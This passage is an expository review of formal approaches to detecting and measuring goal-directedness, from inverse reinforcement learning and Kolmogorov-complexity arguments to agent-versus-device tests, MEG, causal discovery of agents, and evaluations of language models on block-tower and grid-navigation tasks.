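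The remaining problem is that two different rewards can recommend the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires more experiments. Suppose one robot receives a reward only when it reaches its dock, and another gains a point for every metre it moves closer and loses one for every metre it moves away. On an open floor, both drive straight to the dock. When someone puts a long bench across the path, close to the dock, the first robot heads for the end of the bench. The second, if it discounts later points heavily, drives up to the bench first, because that earns points sooner.

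Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how far this approach can go. They study agents that also get some reward for keeping their choices random, in an amount set by a number $\lambda$. Such an agent takes better actions more often but still takes the others sometimes, so its frequencies show how much better it finds one action than another. In a single environment, the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ all have the form

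$$R(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next state and $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Every choice of $v$ gives a reward that fits the same behaviour. If the observer also sees the agent act on the same reward with a different discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, then she has a second equation of this kind. Cao and colleagues prove that the two together fix the reward up to a constant.

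The observer often doesn't need to identify the exact reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides reward functions into groups whose members a given learning method cannot tell apart. If she wants only a good policy for the environment she already has, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one will do. But two rewards in the same group may lead to different predictions about what the robot will do after somebody moves the bench.

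These results let the observer identify an agent's goal, if it has one. The same method would return a reward function for the twitching robot. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) therefore examines to what extent a system can be seen as optimising a goal at all, and other researchers have used Bayesian statistics to compare "agent" with "device" as explanations of a system's behaviour.

### Counting the bits

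The utility function for the twitching robot seems like a cheat because it contains a complete copy of the robot's behaviour. Dennett's test suggests a way to exclude it, which is to accept a goal only if it gives a shorter description of the behaviour than a complete record would.

Suppose a robot makes twenty moves on a grid, each north, south, east or west. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so a list of the moves takes 40 bits. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly these moves and 0 to any others must include the list, plus a little more to say what the list is for, so it is longer than the list alone.

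Now suppose that the robot took a shortest route to a dock, which could be on any of 64 squares. Specifying the square takes only 6 bits. This doesn't determine the route, because a robot that needs to go both north and east can do either first. If the dock is ten squares north and ten east, there are 184,756 shortest routes, and specifying one takes about 17.5 bits. So it takes about 23.5 bits to specify both the dock and the route.

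A goal this simple to specify can't fit every behaviour. There are $2^{40}$ possible sequences of twenty moves, and from a given starting square at most $2^{26}$ of them, or one in 16,384, are direct trips to one of the 64 squares. A robot moving at random will therefore almost never seem to be heading for a dock. *Goals and short descriptions* makes the more general point that most lookup tables cannot be compressed at all, so a policy filled in at random will usually have no short description, in terms of goals or of anything else.

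But I have left out the bits needed to describe the planner, the rule that turns "the dock is here" into moves. If the observer needs 200 bits to write down a method for finding shortest routes, describing one trip takes up to 226 bits with the goal and 40 without it.

However, she has to describe the planner only once. Suppose the robot makes $n$ trips of twenty moves to the same dock from different starting squares. A list of the moves takes $40n$ bits, and the description using the goal takes at most $206 + 20n$, so the goal gives the shorter description by the eleventh trip. When she compares two docks as possible goals, she can ignore the length of the planner, because both descriptions use the same one. But she can do this only if she knows which planner the robot has.

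### Preferences and mistakes

An observer usually doesn't know how well an agent pursues its goals. We naturally say that the crab on the sandpaper wanted to reach its burrow and made a mistake. We could also say that it wanted to stand on the patch of ground it ran to, and succeeded. The run fits both descriptions, which differ about what the crab wants because they differ about how well it pursues what it wants.

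Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer can separate a person's preferences from their errors. They assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy $\pi$, so further observation would add nothing. They define a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The planner captures all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

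Any reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and return $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something in a given programming language.

Imagine a gardener who waters her tomatoes most evenings and sometimes forgets. The reasonable description is that she wants healthy tomatoes and has an imperfect memory. There are also three degenerate descriptions:

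- $(p_\pi, 0)$: she wants nothing. Her planner $p_\pi$ produces the same behaviour whatever reward it receives.
- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, including forgetting. $R_\pi$ is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and the greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: she wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

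$R_\pi$ is Shah's construction again. In the first two descriptions, she always gets what she wants, so there are no errors to describe, while in the last, everything she does is a mistake.

The proof that these descriptions are simple is short. Given any compatible pair, a program can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. And given the policy, a program can build each of the three degenerate pairs with a few extra lines. So for every compatible pair $(p,R)$,

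$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant that covers the extra lines, and the same holds for the other two. All three are therefore about as simple as any description of the gardener can be.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, so the length of the utility function that copied out the twenty moves does not contradict this. If the robot takes shortest routes to a dock, $R_\pi$ can assign 1 to whichever move the route-finding program gives. Any discovery that shortens the description of the behaviour also shortens the description of the degenerate pairs.

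Simplicity also doesn't distinguish the reasonable description from its opposite. If the gardener's real planner and reward are $p$ and $R$, she would behave identically if she wanted the reverse of $R$ and planned in reverse, and adding the two minus signs makes the description barely more complex. So an observer who relies on simplicity has little reason to prefer a gardener who wants healthy tomatoes to one who wants dead tomatoes and is very bad at killing them.

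This all depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a reasonable language, in which operations like adding a minus sign or finding the largest of several numbers have short programs. There is no settled definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary ones seem to meet this condition.

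Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate descriptions are about as simple as the best available, but they only conjecture that the reasonable description is more complicated. They give several arguments for this. A reasonable description of a person has to say how large each of her biases is. In one experiment, looking at the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, a difference that a full description would need to include. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which behaviour is rational, and arguments sometimes change their minds. This suggests that a reasonable description contains choices that the policy doesn't settle. The conjecture seems plausible for people, but for a simple robot that always drives to its dock, the reasonable description may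 be about as short as the others. Even then, simplicity wouldn't favour it over its opposite.

A machine that acts on someone's behalf can do a great deal of harm if it misjudges what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the difference between the best result the machine could have achieved for the person and the one it did achieve. If the machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the maximum possible. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because degenerate pairs of planner and reward function can fit the person's behaviour there too.

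### Which remedies work

Shah suggests that simplicity helps in a more limited way. If an agent explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it, the function must be fairly simple, and he expects simple utility functions to lead to goal-directed behaviour most of the time. Requiring a simple utility function excludes one that copies out a random table, as the twenty moves show. But it still allows the robot that chooses actions beginning with "A", because its utility function, "one point for each such action", is very short.

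Limiting the reward function's complexity doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, since no reward function is simpler than one that is always zero. They point out that limiting the planner's complexity instead doesn't help, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three standard pairs, but someone can get around this by using the first pair in half of the possible states and the second in the rest. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help either, because some versions of the degenerate pairs run about as fast as the policy itself.

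Another remedy is to allow only certain kinds of goals. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has proposed rewards that depend on the state of the environment and not on an arbitrary function of the agent's behaviour. This excludes $R_\pi$ in its plain form and the "A" robot's reward, although both can be expressed again if the state includes a full record of the agent's past actions. It doesn't exclude the zero reward without a further rule. And if the permitted class contains the negative of every reward in it, an observer can still interpret the gardener as wanting dead tomatoes. She could rule this out by assuming that nobody wants dead tomatoes, but that assumption would come from what she already believes about gardeners.

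Kosoy has also given a definition of goal-directed intelligence that combines simplicity with success. For a number $g > 0$, a policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a prior $\zeta$ and a utility function $U$ such that, for every policy $\pi'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U] \;\Longrightarrow\; K(\pi') \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + K(U) + g.$$

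In words, any policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ at this goal must be more complicated than the goal and the beliefs that go with it, by at least $g$ bits. The terms are as follows:

- $\zeta$ is a probability distribution over environments and stands for the agent's initial beliefs.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\pi}[U]$ is the average utility that $\pi$ achieves if $\zeta$ gives the right odds.
- $K(\pi')$ and $K(U)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs for the rival policy and for the utility function.
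- $\zeta_0$ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta)$ measures how far the agent's beliefs are from that standard. It is the average number of extra bits needed to describe an environment drawn from $\zeta_0$ in a code designed for $\zeta$, and it is infinite if $\zeta$ rules out something that $\zeta_0$ allows. An observer can no longer excuse strange behaviour by inventing strange beliefs free of charge.

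If no computable policy does as well as $\pi$, then $g$ is infinite and Kosoy calls the policy perfectly goal-directed.

Suppose that a robot's utility function takes 50 bits, its prior takes 20, and the simplest policy that does at least as well as the robot takes 300. Then $g$ is 300 − 50 − 20 = 230 for this choice of goal and beliefs. If the observer substitutes Shah's utility function, which contains the whole policy, then $K(U)$ is about as large as $K(\pi)$ and $g$ is close to zero. The "A" robot also scores close to zero, because its own policy takes only a few bits, so the simplest policy that does at least as well can't take more.

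In effect, $g$ measures the planning and knowledge that a system needs to pursue a goal well, which the count of 26 bits left out. For a fixed prior and utility function, a policy with a higher $g$ also achieves a higher expected utility. If policy $A$ has a higher $g$ than policy $B$, then some policy $C$ does at least as well as $B$ but is too simple to do as well as $A$. So $A$ achieves a higher expected utility than $C$, and therefore than $B$.

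The definition may underrate some capable agents, because a program that searches through every possible plan can be very short and, given enough time, very effective. A comment on *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* makes this criticism of ADAM, a measure of agency from Kosoy's later work, noting that some very agentic programs might get low scores because explicit optimisation algorithms have low complexity.

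Kosoy's definition deals with all three degenerate pairs. Under a zero utility, the simplest policy does as well as any other, so $g$ is tiny. $R_\pi$ is as complex as the policy. The gardener does as badly as possible on $-R_\pi$, so any simple policy does at least as well as hers. For example, if she wanted dead tomatoes, she would do better by staying indoors.

This works because the definition measures a policy by how well it achieves the goal, which leaves out planners that work backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers need some assumption of this kind and can't get it from observation alone. They call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as rational or as a likely thing to want, and they compare the problem to Hume's claim that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must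 share some of these assumptions. Dennett makes one explicitly when he tells the observer to begin by treating the system as rational.

Even so, Kosoy's definition doesn't fully separate preferences from errors. Suppose a shopper offers more for chocolate after seeing a high number. The observer can call this habit a mistake, or call it a preference and add it to the shopper's utility function. Adding it makes the utility function longer, but it also makes the simplest policy that does as well as the shopper's longer by roughly the same number of bits, because that policy now has to reproduce the habit too. So $g$ hardly changes, and the observer has to decide on other grounds.

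Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the agent for such grounds. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice can fold, or call and let the better hand win, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the two cards. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer who can read Alice's algorithm may find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this is above a half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when this is below a half. But the observer can rely on this only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents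 Alice's chance of winning, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

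## Testing whether a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanism

An observer who can't read Alice's algorithm can still ask whether a goal explains her behaviour better than a description that mentions no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this question into a calculation. It defines a device as a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating". To describe the same system as an agent, the observer assigns it a goal and works out which outputs would achieve that goal.

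"It wants to reach the ground" describes a falling stone poorly because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "keep the temperature close to the setting" is about as short as the rule for switching the heating on and off. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, includes a network that picks strong moves without looking ahead. Describing this network's mechanism takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" takes one line.

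### Ten correct turns

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a hypothesis. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze with ten junctions and takes the turn towards the cheese at every one. On the agent hypothesis, it wants the cheese and makes each correct turn with probability 0.9. On the rival hypothesis, it turns left or right at random. The probabilities of ten correct turns are then

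$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.349 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5^{10} \approx 0.00098.$$

If the observer thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the run, she should now assign the agent hypothesis a probability of 0.349 / (0.349 + 0.00098), or about 0.997.

But random turning is a weak rival. Another possible mechanism is a device that stores this exact sequence of turns and plays it back. Under that hypothesis the run has probability 1, nearly three times its probability under the agent hypothesis. If all three hypotheses start with equal priors, the posterior probability is 0.74 for the playback device and 0.26 for the agent.

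But there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten turns, and before the run the observer had no reason to expect this one. If she divides the device's prior of one-third equally among 1,024 playback devices, one for each sequence, the probability of the agent hypothesis goes back up to 0.994. This particular device ends up more probable than the agent only if its prior is more than about 35% of the agent's. A prior that high would be reasonable if she knew somebody had drilled the mouse on this maze for a month, but not if she thought of the device only after watching the run.

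### Agents and devices on a grid

Orseau and colleagues replace each single hypothesis with a weighted average over many. If $x$ is the sequence of inputs and $y$ the sequence of outputs, the two averages are

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x), \qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that device $d$ gives to the outputs, $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is the probability that they would come from an agent with utility function $u$, and the weights $w$ are priors that add up to 1 in each family. Agents and devices as a whole start at one half each, so the probability that the system is an agent is

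$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}.$$

For devices in general, Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that describes the device. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a device that stores a long sequence has a very small prior.

For agents, the observer needs a model of the environment, which the agent may still be learning. For each utility function, she works out the best action in every situation. She assumes that the agent takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. She can average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 instead of guessing one. For the mouse in the maze, the average probability of ten correct turns is 1/11, or about 0.091. This is lower than 0.349 but still 93 times the probability under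 random turning. To infer which goal the agent has, she multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the behaviour given that goal and compares the results.

The planner causes the same problem here as when we counted bits for the robot and its dock. A general programming language can express a planner, so anyone can rewrite an agent as a device by adding the planner's length to the description once. Over a long run, this addition makes little difference to the score. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. But this scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by lowering the prior on each utility function, for example from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$.

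Their experiments use a simpler set of hypotheses. A triangle moves up, down, left or right on a grid that contains walls and four balloons. The four possible goals are to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. A device's move depends only on what is in the cell in front of it and which way it last moved. This makes 24 situations, and about 280 trillion rules that assign one move to each. The device model gives each move a probability of one quarter the first time a situation comes up, then raises the probability of the moves the triangle makes in that situation.

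The table shows how well each family predicted six paths. The scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, measured in nats, and a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
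| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 (92.14 if the goal can't change) |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 nats makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The slow trip to the blue balloon counts even more strongly as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and the triangle would be unlikely to get there by simply reacting to what was in front of it. (For the path along the walls, the paper reports a gap of 17.24 nats although its own scores differ by 25.46, but the device wins easily on either figure.)

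On the path with a change of target, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before arriving. If the agent can have only one goal, the device explains this path better. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent switch goals with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. A switch at step 20 to one of the four goals carries a penalty of about 4.4 nats, and the agent description then explains the path better by 34 nats. The penalty is important because without it, an observer could change the goal at every step and explain any path.

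The random path is classified as a device with probability 0.92, but only because the device is the better of two bad explanations. Guessing each move with probability one quarter would have given a log loss of 138.6 nats, lower than for either explanation. The calculation assumes that the system belongs to one of the two families, so it can't show that neither fits. Similarly, a mechanical rule was the better explanation for the walls, but it was never compared with the goal of avoiding walls, because the list of goals contained only balloons. This is consistent with the account of Orseau and colleagues, who present the probability as subjective and expect it to depend on what the observer knows and how much she can compute.

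### Measuring a goal against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better a utility function predicts a system's behaviour than random guessing does. Because the comparison is with chance, it doesn't require a list of devices.

A utility function predicts nothing until the observer says how well the system pursues it, so MEG considers every possible level of success. For each average utility that the system could achieve, it takes the policy that achieves exactly this much and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, these policies have the form

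$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s])},$$

where $s$ is what the system sees and $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]$ is the average utility of taking action $a$. When $\beta$ is 0 the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is very large the system almost always takes the best action. If $\Pi_U$ is the set of all such policies for the utility function $U$, then

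$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A_t|}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $|A_t|$ is the number of actions it can choose from at step $t$.

Take a mouse at one junction that turns towards the cheese 90% of the time, and let $U$ be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The policy in $\Pi_U$ that predicts it best also turns the right way 90% of the time, which requires $\beta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

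$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.469 + 1 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

A mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that always chooses correctly scores 1 bit. Scores for separate choices add up, so a mouse that is right 90% of the time at each of ten junctions scores 5.3 bits. A high total may therefore just mean that the task was long.

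Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting $\beta$ is halved. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, with a negative $\beta$. The score is the same whether we say the mouse wants the cheese and always gets it wrong or wants to avoid it, much as simplicity didn't favour either reading of the gardener. As an optional fix, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

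An observer who doesn't know the system's utility function can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. The class must exclude functions that depend on the system's own actions, because otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score by the construction in the previous section. The observer doesn't always have to look far into the future. If the system's choices affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system scores at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week.

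The experiments use a grid of four rows and ten columns, with a cliff along the top row and a goal at the end of it. A wind sometimes blows the agent one square further up than it intended. The environment gives a reward of 10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The first experiment mixed increasing amounts of randomness into a good policy. With 10% randomness, the score was 2.4 nats when measured using the environment's own reward, and 26.1 nats when a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. At 50%, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and from 70% upwards both were close to zero.

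The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably comes from how MEG models mistakes. Its policies make a mistake less often the more utility it would lose, while a policy with a fixed amount of randomness is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. A utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff would fit such a policy better.

In the second experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal region grew from one square to four. This made the task easier, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 nats with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The best utility function the program could find scored between 32.1 and 35.4 throughout. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true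 reward did.

MEG compares a goal only with chance, so a system with a high score could still be a device. In a maze that never changes, the mouse that replays ten stored turns gets the full 10 bits.

### Changing what the actions do

While the maze stays the same, observation alone cannot distinguish the playback mouse from one that wants the cheese. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, therefore propose a test that requires intervention. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if somebody fitted a wider one. Kenton and colleagues criticise *Agents and Devices* for considering only what a system actually does, which could mean classifying such a rock as an agent. They add that when a system makes only one binary choice,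 its behaviour is already too short for any goal to compress.

Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese in the ten-junction maze so that the route needs the opposite turn at five junctions, and lets the mouse learn the new location. If the mouse then makes ten correct turns, the first changed turn rules out the playback device. Even a device that gets one stored turn in ten wrong gives the new run a probability $9^5$ (59,049) times lower than the agent hypothesis does. A sceptic could propose a device that stores a second sequence for the new position, but she would have to extend it every time someone moved the cheese, whereas "it wants the cheese" would stay the same length.

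In an example from *Discovering Agents*, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right across some ice. It reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If somebody alters the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should start choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice the change.

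Further interventions can show what the mouse was trying to achieve by changing its policy. The experimenter can make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, for example by using a lottery. If changes to the ice no longer affect the mouse's policy, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. She can also stop the mouse's choice from having any effect by carrying it to a square she has picked. If the mouse still changes its choice whenever she moves the cheese, the effects of that choice are not the reason.

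Kenton and colleagues turn this procedure into an algorithm. It varies one feature of the world at a time, holding everything else fixed, and records which features alter which policies. They prove that it correctly identifies the decisions and what each decision is for. The proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, breaks ties consistently and can learn about each intervention. It also assumes that the experimenter can make each part of the world respond to the others in any way she likes. No real mouse meets these conditions. The basic test is still useful for an imperfect agent, but the proof doesn't guarantee its result.

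The causal definition also implies, surprisingly, that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They treat programs trained by reinforcement learning in the same way, since most of them stop learning after training. If the rules of go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's network would keep playing for territory until somebody retrained it. Orseau and colleagues would still call the network an agent based on its games under the old rules, while on the causal definition the agent is the network plus its training.

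*Measuring Goal-Directedness* raises a difficulty for this test, using a mouse that sees the cheese and runs towards it. If the experimenter treats the position of the cheese as something the mouse observes, the mouse follows the same policy wherever the cheese is, and the algorithm finds no agent. If she treats the position as a background condition, the mouse has a different policy for each position and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the distinction more concrete with repeated trials. A background condition stays the same from one trial to the next, so the mouse can learn it. This works well enough in a laboratory, but the experimenter still decides what counts as a trial.

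### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard direct most of their criticism at MEG. They first consider a grid with no cheese, where every path is equally good, so an observer can't distinguish a mouse wandering at random from one looking for cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot affect. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* had already proved that the score is zero when a system's decisions can't influence the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in this case, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no such goal. They are right, but this does little to undermine MEG, because the score measures how much evidence of a goal the behaviour provides, and here it provides none. A mouse that searches the empty grid thoroughly because it expects to find cheese is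 a harder case for MEG. Its behaviour does provide evidence of a goal, but only to an observer who models what the mouse believes.

They then replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move, and accept that the same proof may deal with it. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Here the mouse's choice does affect its path, so they say that the answer depends on how one formalises the problem. If the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, however, the score is zero, because all policies achieve the same utility and the most random of them is to choose at random. The score changes only if the observer also lets the utility depend on the route.

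It is harder to answer their objection that the measures can't easily tell wanting this piece of cheese from wanting any piece. Interventions can help, such as swapping the cheese for another piece or offering a piece that the mouse can take now but not eat until tomorrow. But a goal can always be made slightly narrower by adding another detail. This problem arises in practice, since a goal narrower than the real one scored almost twice as high in the cliff experiment.

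Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If two mice go after the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, and a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. They argue that the kind of diagram MEG uses assumes a single agent, and that the game theory needed for two or more quickly requires too much computation. The objection about computation seems right for anything much larger than a toy problem. *Discovering Agents* does allow several agents whose policies depend on one another, but its proof assumes that they all play a perfect equilibrium, in which each responds optimally to the others. This assumption is least plausible for a mouse that may be bluffing.

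They also find looking inside the system unsatisfactory. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, with nothing in common for a classifier to find. They acknowledge that the kind of classifier may explain the result, although two kinds failed. The test is also narrow, because the networks only sorted points and never acted on anything, and the classifier saw their weights rather than their activity.

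Rajcic and Søgaard recommend running systems in realistic simulations and watching how their behaviour develops, without trying to say what the goal is. Orseau and colleagues would share much of Rajcic and Søgaard's scepticism about objective measures, since they call their own definition relative. But their scores are not arbitrary, because the behaviour determines the result once an observer has chosen her hypotheses and priors. Anyone who makes the same choices will get the same number. The observer can also find out that she was wrong about the goal by moving the cheese and seeing whether the agent still heads for it.

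### Measurements on language models

Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's complaints is that these measures confuse wanting a goal with being able to reach it. They give credit for a partial solution to Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who ask how fully a language model uses the abilities it has. If $R$ is the result of a task, they define goal-directedness as

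$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, then its score is 2/3. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds towers as tall as its abilities allow.

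Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, all of them now superseded. Each model worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. It could measure any block any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. To work out which towers a model would choose if it made full use of its abilities, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated its choice 10,000 times with errors of this size.

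Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had a tower to build than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. The length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the decline, because Google's models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

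Goal-directedness also differed from ability in a task where the models had to plan and build two towers of equal height, with some actions going wrong at random. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task imperfectly but scored very high for goal-directedness, because they built about as well as they did when building was the whole task. Two GPT-4 models scored lower because they built almost flawlessly when that was their only task but did no better than the others on the larger one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

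These scores are accurate only if the models try their hardest in the small tasks. If a model is careless there too, it will look less able than it is, and its score will be too high. The scores also concern only the goal in the prompt. If developers have trained a model to keep its answers short, it might stop measuring in pursuit of that goal instead.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, on navigating grids 7 to 15 squares wide that it could see in full. All of its moves were optimal on open grids, and 67% were in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

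The researchers then added a key to some of the grids. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model collected it and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. They suggest the model may associate keys with making progress in games. In the terms of *Agents and Devices*, one could describe this as a second goal or as a reaction to the word "key". The experiment doesn't show which description is better.

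They also tested whether the model's wrong moves made sense given what it believed about the grid. They trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The reconstruction placed the model and its goal roughly in the right areas but showed the walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

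Some of these matches would happen by chance, because often two of the four possible moves bring the model closer to the goal. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several likely positions for the model and the goal, but this also lets more moves count as correct. The researchers also replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they did it at every layer at once. So they could read a rough map from one layer, but they couldn't show that the model uses it to choose its moves.

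## When a system's states can be read as beliefs and goals

An observer who knows how a system works inside can decide whether it has a goal without comparing predictions. The observer assigns a belief to each of the system's internal states, then checks whether these beliefs change with new evidence as a rational agent's should. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, developed this method for systems that only receive information, and Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added actions and goals. Their test gives a yes or a no, whereas the tests in the previous section gave a score. It also requires the observer to know exactly how the system's internal states change, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption.

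### A counter that controls a pump

Suppose a well either has water or is dry, and this never changes. Once a minute a sensor reports "water" or "dry", and each report has an 80% chance of being right. A controller keeps a count that starts at 0, goes up by one with each "water" and down by one with each "dry". It runs a pump whenever the count is 2 or more.

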